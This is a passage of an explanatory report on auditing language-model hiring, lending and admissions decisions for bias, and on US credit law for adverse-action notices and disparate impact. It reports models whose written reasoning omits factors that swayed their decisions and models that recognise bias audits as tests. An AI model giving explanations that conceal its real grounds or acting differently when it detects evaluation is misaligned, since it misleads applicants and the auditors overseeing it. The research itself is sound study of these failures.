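| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
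| Female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic-sounding name | +0.001 (not significant) |

Adding up weights like these accounts for 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores. A client could check whether each item is relevant to the job, much as employers following the 1978 Guidelines compare a test with the job. Most items plainly are, but the penalty for charging too little is harder to defend. Gemini's explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of limited experience, but each profile already states the freelancer's experience. Because the experiment varied rate and experience independently, a developer with nine years of experience can lose points for a low rate that supposedly suggests inexperience.

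Gemini also weighed some attributes differently depending on the name. Men with Arabic-sounding names lost 0.071 fewer points for inexperience than men with European-sounding names, but 0.068 more for having no reputation on the platform. Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as applying fundamentally different criteria to different groups. That seems too strong, since these effects are about a thirtieth the size of the penalty for inexperience. Names and education counted for more, though, when the researchers asked Gemini to rank profiles side by side.

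The method tests only the attributes that researchers put in the profile. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of profiles, so adding ten would multiply it by 1,024. Real résumés contain hundreds of details, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

### Searching for influences automatically

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had another language model make that choice. They tested seven models on 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, looking for what they call unverbalized biases. These are features that shift a model's decisions but rarely appear as a justification in its written reasoning.

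Software first sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar cases and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 cases and proposes "concepts" that might sway a decision, such as gender, tone or seniority. o3 isn't given the tested model's answers, so its suggestions can't simply follow chance patterns in them.

For each concept, a second model writes two versions of every case, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens or removes it. These edits often change more than the concept. For example, when the editing model shortened résumés to test the effect of length, it also removed achievements. Another model therefore judges a sample of up to 100 pairs per concept, and the concept is kept only if at least three-quarters of them isolate it well. This check removed 235 of 556 concepts.

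The tested model then decides on both versions of each case. Most pairs get the same decision twice and give no evidence either way. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the pairs that flip. If *b* cases succeed only in the first version and *c* only in the second, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If the concept has no effect, *b* and *c* should be roughly equal and the statistic small. Suppose a lender's model evaluates 1,000 applications, each in a formal and a casual version, and approves 60 only in the formal version and 30 only in the casual one. The effect size is 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. The statistic is 10, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 0.16% of the time. If the split were 115 to 85, the effect would still be 3 points, but the statistic would drop to 4.5 and the probability would rise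 to 3.4%. The evidence is weaker in the second case because more decisions change in both directions, which makes a difference of 30 more likely to occur by chance.

Testing many concepts risks what the Guidelines call capitalization on chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts. For 100 concepts, the threshold is 0.05%, and neither of the examples above would pass. The test begins with about 200 cases and roughly doubles the sample at each stage. It drops concepts that have almost no chance of reaching significance and stops early on those with overwhelming evidence, which must meet an even stricter threshold at first. Stopping early cut costs by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for the whole study.

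Finally, the search discards a concept as openly acknowledged if more than 30% of the tested model's written explanations cite it as a factor in the decision. Another model reads these explanations, first for the original applications and later for the pairs that flipped. Repeating a fact from the application is not supposed to count as citing the concept.

To test the method, the researchers instructed one model to follow biases they had chosen. The search found 34 of the 40 biases the model was told to hide and correctly excluded all 40 it was told to state. It missed the other six because the model used to read the explanations misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the concept. That model's classifications matched those of human judges in 84% of cases.

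### Names, religion and tone of voice

The search produced 52 findings, with effects of between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. The table groups them by task.

| Task | Version the model favoured | Models affected, of 7 | Gain in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black, or with a Black-sounding name | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Speaks Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
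| Loans | Female | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Fluent English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Female | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minority | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, and its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions than for those from the majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Debt is a relevant ground for a lending decision, so a reviewer who read only one of these explanations would probably have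 accepted it.

In another case, a janitor reported an annual income of $156,564 on a loan application. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude rejected it, explaining that the income might be fraudulent because janitors rarely earn that much. When the same application described him as African American, Claude approved the loan and cited his strong income.

A less familiar finding is that formal language can change a model's decision, which an audit limited to protected groups would not have tested. Gemma 3 27B rejected a man who wanted $73,937 to "take a nice vacation", calling the purpose of the loan a red flag, but approved him when he asked for the same sum in formal English. Across the loan applications, formal language raised the model's approval rate by 4.4 percentage points, and the model cited tone in 2.4% of the cases where the wording changed its decision.

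The 95% confidence intervals for 17 of the 52 effects include zero, which seems to contradict the claim that all 52 are significant. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. The McNemar results are the better guide to whether an effect exists, but the size of many of these effects remains uncertain.

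Arcuschin and colleagues stress that an influence is not improper just because a model fails to mention it. On another model, their search flagged a lower ratio of loan to income, which raised approvals by 3.7 points, the same amount as religion did for Claude. The evidence for this finding was weaker than their own threshold seems to require. Few people would object to a lender considering that ratio. The experiment treats the two findings alike, so a person has to judge that the ratio is a proper ground for a lending decision and religion is not.

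Formal tone is harder to classify. People who write formally might repay more reliably, which would make tone predictively relevant, but the loan applications were synthetic, so there are no repayment data to test this. Even with such data, some people would object to penalizing applicants for sounding casual. The preference for Spanish speakers could reflect the usefulness of the skill, although the job description didn't ask for languages. The researchers tested this explanation by trying four languages on four models, with 200 pairs for each combination. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French never added more than 2 and German never more than 1. This suggests that Spanish partly worked as a cue to ethnicity, though the samples were small and the results would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

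The search also leaves out improper influences that a model mentions. It found no unverbalized biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's university admissions decisions, largely because the model discussed applicants' backgrounds so freely. For one of the concepts tested, the model mentioned race in 67.5% of ordinary applications, sometimes inferring from a first name that an applicant belonged to a minority and counting this in her favour. Someone enforcing a relevance rule would want to know about these openly stated influences too, and the largest effects were often among them. In one hiring test, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and the model always cited location.

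### How the question affects the answer

Results like these depend on how the researcher asks. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time but penalised some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested in September whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each area, the models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. Only the names on the applications signalled race and gender.

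They found no reversal. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. This difference was in the same direction as in the aid study but about half as large.

A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect, so Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants in the hiring rankings as large as the biggest ranking penalty in the aid study. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

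The order of the applications had an effect comparable to that of the names. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The uncertainty around the difference is wide enough to include zero, so the data don't show that order matters more.

Their own audit also went wrong at first. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones, but a scheduling error had attached Black names to weaker applications more often. Once they compared names on the same applications, as a matched-pair test requires, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01.

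Order effects can be far larger than the one Vohra and Ravikiran measured. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four open models pairs of résumés of known quality for 14 jobs in India. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger résumé 58% more often when it came second than when it came first, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. Both models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. The later résumé had the advantage here, whereas the first had it in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings. An employer therefore can't correct for order without measuring its effect for the particular model and task.

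Whether a test records scores or yes-or-no decisions also affects what it can detect. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. A test that recorded only the decisions would have shown no effect. The experiment also shows a failure to respond to relevant features, which a model can have even if it ignores every irrelevant one. Audits of names don't test for this failure. When asked directly which qualifications a résumé showed, MiniMax-M3 identified only 26% of the missing required ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

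### What replicates, and what a clean result leaves open

The direction of the racial and gender gaps has been fairly consistent across studies. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black and female candidates, as did Arcuschin and colleagues, but the two studies used the same résumés and some of the same models, so their results are not fully independent. Bone and colleagues found the same general tendency with different materials. They generated vacancies and candidates for 76 occupations from American labour-market data and had ten open models choose between two candidates, showing each pair in both orders.

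Arcuschin and colleagues suggested that the preference may come from companies overcorrecting during post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Bone and colleagues compared each model before and after this stage. Post-training moved the models 1.1 to 1.5 points further towards Black and female candidates on average, but a few models accounted for most of the shift. Without two of them, the change for race was close to zero. Overcorrection therefore doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the preference in most of these models.

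The size of the gaps has replicated much less well. Hoffmann and colleagues found almost no average effect of names, and Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result conflicts with the earlier findings less than it appears to, because their prompts were minimal, with no company description and no limit on how many candidates to accept. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts. The newer models have not been tested with the same realistic prompts, so it is unclear whether they have improved or were just given an easier test.

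The finding that models' written reasoning doesn't mention their biases has replicated better than any particular gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks found this by searching explanations for mentions of race and gender, and Arcuschin and colleagues found it with a separate method on three tasks. Training a model to reason at length didn't obviously help. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, only one of which was trained this way, and each had three lending biases that its written reasoning didn't mention.

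An employer whose model passes one of these audits can't rule out bias, partly because the audit can miss small effects. With 1,600 pairs and a significance threshold of 0.1%, the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* would reliably detect an effect of about 4.6 percentage points if the decision flipped in a fifth of the pairs. It would often miss a 3-point effect, which would still change the outcome for 30 of every 1,000 applicants.

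An average difference can also be zero while individual decisions vary widely. In the Indian study, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened IT résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Roy and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it may reflect random variation more than caste, but the lower score would hurt the applicant either way.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked them what the request had been for. In 89% of cases, the models described it as a fairness or bias test. They had ranked the applications equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about racial bias. When the researchers disguised the test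 by varying the applications' quality, models recognised it in only 2% of cases. Models shown a single application never said unprompted that it was a test. Most of the other experiments showed applications one at a time, so this is a smaller concern for them.

Features are hardest to test when changing them also changes something else. Age had the largest effect in the study by Bone and colleagues. After post-training, the penalty for older candidates ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points across the ten models, and it had increased in eight of them. The hiring results in *Biases in the Blind Spot* include no finding about age. The search proposed age, but the edits that made candidates look older also gave them longer careers, so the checking model rejected every pair. Bone and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the graduation date. But this gives a 50-year-old the same work history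 as a 30-year-old despite more years since college, and a model might respond to that difference instead of to age.

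## Reasons lenders must give when they refuse credit

Unlike the hiring rules described above, American credit law gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and extended in 1976, a lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse-action notice that gives its specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write that this duty is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants improve their finances or correct errors in their records.

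### Who sends a notice, and what goes in it

The U.S. Code gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. Applicants are entitled to reasons for adverse action, which includes refusing credit, closing an account and worsening an account's terms. Offering a smaller loan than the applicant wanted is adverse action only if the applicant doesn't accept the offer. The lender can give its reasons when it notifies the applicant of the action, or explain that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them.

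Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers, defines a creditor as anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms. A broker who only refers applicants to lenders doesn't have to send notices. A company that sells scoring software seems to be exempt too, unless it takes part in the decisions, so a lender may have to explain a model that someone else built. The rules are looser for some lenders and borrowers. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks, and a lender that had no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally.

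Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has to be specific about why it made its decision and name the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, doesn't require a specific number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

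The same document requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender based the refusal on a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. A lender that relied on a credit score from an outside agency can't simply pass on the agency's list of factors that lowered the score.

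### Disclosing a factor without defending it

A lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The official interpretation gives "age of automobile" as an example. The lender doesn't have to explain the connection or say how the factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

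Lenders' duty to give reasons exposes irrelevant features but doesn't ban them. A lender whose model marked people down for their make of phone could comply by writing "make of phone" on the notice. Disclosure might embarrass the lender into dropping the feature, and a puzzled applicant might complain. But the rule requires only that the notice be faithful to the lender's actual reasons, not that those reasons be relevant.

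The requirement to give reasons also leaves gaps in what applicants learn. A feature that slightly lowers everyone's score may never be a principal reason for any one refusal. In the earlier postcode example, the lender's notice could list postcode, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that postcode was standing in for group membership. And applicants who get the credit they asked for receive no reasons. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) illustrates this last gap with two financially similar applicants from different demographic groups. A model approves one mainly because of credit score and income, and the other mainly because of employment history and collateral. Popoola and Sheppard consider this unlawful discrimination, but neither applicant would receive a notice that might reveal it.

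### A soundness standard tied to age

Regulation B also describes a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Such a system has to meet four conditions:

- The developer based it on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests.
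- The developer built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed to keep it predictive.

According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, the four conditions determine whether a system may use age as a predictive factor. They are not a general requirement for credit models. The regulation classes any system that fails them as "judgmental", the same category as a loan officer's personal assessment. A lender can still use such a system, but it may consider age only to assess some other element of creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's income is likely to continue. Even a system that meets all four conditions may not count age against an applicant who is 62 or older, and it may not use any other prohibited characteristic, such as race or sex, as a variable.

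The four conditions, like criterion validation in hiring, test the predictive relevance of the whole system, so a system full of odd features can pass if its scores predict default. Revalidation would catch a feature like sneaker colour only after it stopped predicting. The rules for judgmental systems come closer to testing each feature, because an element of creditworthiness must have a "demonstrable relationship" to whether the applicant is creditworthy. But the regulation applies this test only to a few sensitive uses of information, such as age.

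### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular, a statement of how it reads the law, confirming that lenders who use complex algorithms to make credit decisions owe applicants accurate reasons, like any other lender. A second circular, in 2023, addressed the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. Lenders using AI or complex models often could not rely on that checklist, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

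Neither circular is still in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau gave the general reasons that it now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. The Bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

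Lenders must still give accurate reasons after the CFPB withdrew its two circulars. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal didn't change the statute, Regulation B, or the regulation's official interpretation. In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB complained that many of its past interpretations were inconsistent with the law, but it didn't single out either circular. Courts may still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive. The 2026 rule described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* removed disparate impact from the regulation but didn't change lenders' duty to give notice.

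The main point of the 2023 circular arguably follows from the official interpretation anyway. If a lender refused someone because a model scored their recent purchases poorly, ticking "insufficient income" as the nearest box would not accurately describe the factor scored. Lenders no longer have official detail on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models, and they have less reason to expect the CFPB to enforce that duty.

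### Reading reasons off a scorecard

For decades, many lenders have used scorecards, which add up points for each characteristic of an applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how the traditional kind works. The developer divides each characteristic into categories and compares how common each category is among defaulters and non-defaulters. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of non-defaulters use most of their available credit, that category's "weight of evidence" is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A regression then determines how much each characteristic counts. An applicant using 85% of their credit gets the same points for that characteristic whether they have a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments.

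Because each factor adds its own points, a lender can compare them one by one with those of other applicants. Suppose a simple scorecard uses payment history (*h*), account age (*a*) and unused credit (*u*), each measured from 0 to 1:

score = 40*h* + 25*a* + 20*u*

The pass mark is 60. An applicant with values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 scores 35 and is refused. The official interpretation allows the lender to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with either the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average among all applicants. In this example, the first group averages 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and all applicants average 0.75, 0.7 and 0.5.

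| | Payment history | Account age | Unused credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 24 | 5 | 6 | 35 |
| Marginal passers' average | 36 | 10 | 16 | 62 |
| All applicants' average | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 57.5 |
| Shortfall against marginal passers | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 6 | 12.5 | 4 | 22.5 |

Payment history is the top reason when the lender compares the applicant with people who only just pass, because they tend to have newer accounts and good payment records. Account age is the top reason when the comparison is with applicants in general, because old accounts are common among them. A lender that gives two reasons would name payment history and unused credit under the first method, and account age and payment history under the second. Both notices would be accurate and lawful.

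The first notice would probably be more useful to this applicant, who needs 25 more points. A perfect payment history would add 16 points and using none of the available credit would add 14, which together would be enough. The applicant can work on both, but can only wait for an account to get older.

The choice of method can also determine whether an irrelevant feature is disclosed. Suppose the second factor in the scorecard were the age of the applicant's car instead of the age of the account, with the same numbers. A lender giving two reasons would have to name the car's age if it compared the applicant with all applicants, but could leave it out if it compared them only with applicants who narrowly passed. The official interpretation forbids leaving out a principal reason, but lets the lender choose the method that determines which reasons are principal.

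### Shapley values for a complex model

Many newer credit models don't assign each factor separate points that can be compared. A gradient-boosted model, for example, combines many small decision trees, so the effect of heavy borrowing can depend on other details, such as payment history and the age of the credit file. Shapley values are one way to divide such a model's score among the factors that produced it.

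Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing adverse-action notices. The lender first groups related inputs into factors that it can describe to an applicant, such as credit history, and chooses an approved profile as a reference. It then changes the reference profile into the applicant's profile one factor at a time, recording how much each change raises the predicted risk. A factor's effect can depend on which factors have already changed, so the procedure averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The factors with the largest averages become the reasons on the notice. With ten factors there are 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 different mixtures of the two profiles, so a computer can calculate the averages exactly.

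The order doesn't matter for the scorecard above. Lowering payment history from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, always reduces the score by 12 points. With the average marginal passer as the reference, the Shapley values are therefore 12, 5 and 10, the same as the shortfalls in the table.

The order in which factors are changed matters when they interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default), but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Whichever of the two interacting factors is changed second is assigned the whole 4, and the other is assigned nothing. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2. A notice that gave the two factors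 with the highest Shapley values would list missed payments and recent inquiries.

Grouping the inputs makes the notice readable and the explanation more reliable. The share of credit in use is the balance divided by the credit limit, so changing only one of these three inputs would create a record that no real applicant could have. The model's output for such a record would be a poor basis for an explanation, so Sudjianto and Burakov treat all three as one factor.

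The choice of reference matters as much here as it does for a scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. The delinquency counted most against the applicant when the comparison was with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Credit use did when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency records and used 27% of their credit on average. The official interpretation's first method, which compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, would not settle which reason to report, because both groups had passed.

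Anyone who uses these attributions to check for discrimination needs to measure every applicant against the same reference. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of a model that treats income identically for two groups. An applicant earning $60,000 is $10,000 above one group's average of $50,000, while an applicant earning $62,000 is only $7,000 above the other group's average of $55,000. If an auditor measured each applicant against their own group's average, income would wrongly seem to count for less in the second case.

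A factor can also have a large Shapley value but add little to what the lender knows about the risk of default. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a separate measure of this, which compares the odds of default with and without knowledge of the factor, given everything else in the file. If people with otherwise similar records have a 10% chance of default, and learning about an applicant's credit use raises this to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. The measure is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. If a credit file records the same missed payment in two fields, each field adds nothing once the lender knows the other, so the measure is zero for each, even if the model marks the applicant down for both.

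This measures a feature's predictive relevance for one applicant, while a Shapley value measures how the model used the feature. Under Regulation B, lenders have to report only how the model used it. A lender that calculated both could find cases where its stated reason added almost nothing to what it already knew. However, the estimates were least reliable for weak effects. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, even the best method worked well only if the lender's full model was accurate.

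### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

A lender using a language model can't just print the model's own explanation, because such explanations often omit features that changed the decision. The lender needs a way to check whether a proposed notice is faithful to the decision. Researchers have developed many measures of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues show that these measures can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

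Suppose a model adds 4 points of risk if an applicant has a past default, a court judgment, or both, and 3 points for high debt. An applicant with all three has 7 points and is refused. The lender's notice could name only the default or only the debt.

| Reason on the notice | Fall in risk if this factor is removed | Fall in risk if everything else is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Past default | 0 | 3 |
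| High debt | 3 | 4 |

Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the factors named in an explanation are removed, and a larger fall is better. The notice about debt does better on this measure, because removing the default changes nothing while the court judgment remains. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the named factors are kept, and a smaller fall is better. The notice about the default does better here, because the default alone accounts for 4 of the 7 points.

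A third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give a number for each factor. The evaluator uses these numbers to predict how the score will change when the input changes, then averages the squared errors. The Shapley values in this example are 2 for the default, 2 for the judgment and 3 for the debt. If the evaluator removes one factor at a time, these values have an average squared error of about 2.7, while the values 0, 0 and 3 have no error. If the evaluator removes all three factors together, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 7, while the other set is wrong by 4. Which explanation scores better therefore depends on which changes the evaluator tries.

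Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way to combine the results. They argue that the measures disagree because this kind of explanation leaves its claim unspecified. "High debt" could mean that the refusal depended on the debt, or that the debt alone would have been enough for a refusal. In the example, an evaluator can already check either claim exactly, so someone has to decide what the notice claims, and more precise measurement would not remove the disagreement.

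This seems right for the measures Shanklin and colleagues studied, but those measures all test a fixed model by changing its inputs, and none retrains the model without a feature. Someone might also disagree more fundamentally about what faithfulness means, and hold that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation and measure they examined.

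### What credit law can settle

Shanklin and colleagues find good support in the law on adverse-action notices for comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval line. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application, and applicants learn more from a comparison with the standard they missed than from a comparison with someone who passed easily. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this comparison, although its published illustration used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

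The official interpretation supports this choice but does not require it. Its first method uses applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, as Shanklin and colleagues note, but its second uses all applicants. A lender could therefore reject Shanklin and colleagues' argument, report account age as the top reason in the scorecard example, and still comply.

The law gives much less guidance on interacting factors. In the earlier example, the Shapley ranking put missed payments and inquiries on the notice, with values of 3 and 2.5. But correcting either the short credit history or the high credit use would lower the applicant's risk by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the applicant's file listed the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. A notice with four reasons would have included every factor in this example, but the same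 problem would arise with a model that uses dozens.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. When an applicant has both a default and a court judgment, and either one triggers the same penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. This ranking would therefore attribute a large part of the applicant's risk to neither factor. Shapley values would divide the 4 points equally between them. The official interpretation requires lenders to name the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect, so it doesn't settle which approach to use.

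A lender can't resolve the question by showing that its notices score well on a measure of faithfulness, because the measure may already have an answer built into it. Shanklin and colleagues proved that, among notices of the same length, the ones the Wells Fargo procedure selects are exactly the ones that score highest on a particular correlation measure. An auditor who used that measure would always give the procedure's notices the highest score for their length, including the notice that left out credit use.

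## What happens when lending models exclude protected inputs

A lender can send every rejected applicant an accurate notice and still turn down one group far more often than another. Until 2026, federal credit law treated such gaps much as employment law treats gaps in hiring under *Griggs*. A lender whose practice had a disparate impact had to justify it, and courts accepted only justifications based on creditworthiness.

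### A manifest relationship to creditworthiness

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) traces this standard to a handful of court rulings. In 1997 a federal court in Illinois held that a lender must show that its practice "has a manifest relationship to the creditworthiness of the applicant". In 2008 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the argument that competitive "market forces" justified Countrywide Bank's different loan terms for Black and white borrowers.

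Under these rulings, data that produces a racial gap in prices must help predict repayment, not just profit. A lender that wants to maximize profit has a reason to charge more to people who don't shop around or who have few other lenders nearby. Data on either could be highly relevant to profit, but it could not justify a racial gap in prices, because neither fact shows whether the borrower will repay.

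It is less clear whether every input needs a link to creditworthiness or only the model as a whole. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, took the stricter view. Its guidance, cited by Gillis in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), required the variable behind a disparity to have "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness", so a strong correlation that nobody could explain would not have been enough. When Coots and colleagues were writing, no court had applied these principles to prices set by an algorithm.

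### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, and the change took effect on 21 July. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to credit. It now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act provides for no such test. Under the new official interpretation, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis.

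The intent requirement makes a big difference for learned models, because they can learn proxies that nobody designed. The lender in the earlier postcode example would now be safe under Regulation B unless someone had chosen postcode to disadvantage group B. The outcome is less clear if the lender later discovered the proxy and kept using it, since knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

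The Bureau mainly argues that the old test conflicted with the statute's wording. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that Congress modelled the statute on *Griggs* and that regulators and courts read it that way for 50 years. It also cites the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*, which allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court reasoned that a discrimination law covers such claims if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's mindset. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a ban on discriminating "on the basis of" race or sex refers to consequences. Judges will decide this for themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

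Two lawsuits ask courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, arguing that the rule contradicts the statute and that the Bureau's process for making it was inadequate. The Bureau allowed 32 days for comments, received more than 60,000, and adopted its proposal almost unchanged. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. NCLC's lawyers help represent the plaintiffs in that suit, so NCLC's account of the rule is not neutral.

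Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under other laws, as the law firm Cooley warns. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The federal housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot overturn the Supreme Court decision that allows such claims. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the main alternative is state law, which varies. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland wrote discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026. But Regulation B itself now relies on keeping protected characteristics, and deliberate proxies for them, out of the decision.

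### A simulated mortgage lender

Gillis tested how well this kind of protection works by simulating a lender that uses machine learning. The data came from about 3,000 mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected around 40 variables on each one, including the applicant's debts, credit history, employment, race, age and marital status.

The data did not record who repaid, so Gillis simulated defaults. Gillis used a statistical model to estimate each application's chance of rejection, then scaled these estimates to match published default rates. Gillis then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers to predict default and used it to set prices for 2,000 others.

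If loan officers in 1990 rejected minority applicants unfairly, their prejudice would appear in the simulation as a higher risk of default. The sizes of the racial gaps in Gillis's results are therefore poor evidence about real borrowers, and Gillis warns against reading them that way. The simulation is more useful for showing how removing inputs changes a model.

### Deleting the protected characteristic

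In 2019 a man complained that his Apple Card had a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". To test whether excluded characteristics can still be inferred, Gillis deleted age and marital status from the Boston data and tried to predict them from the remaining variables.

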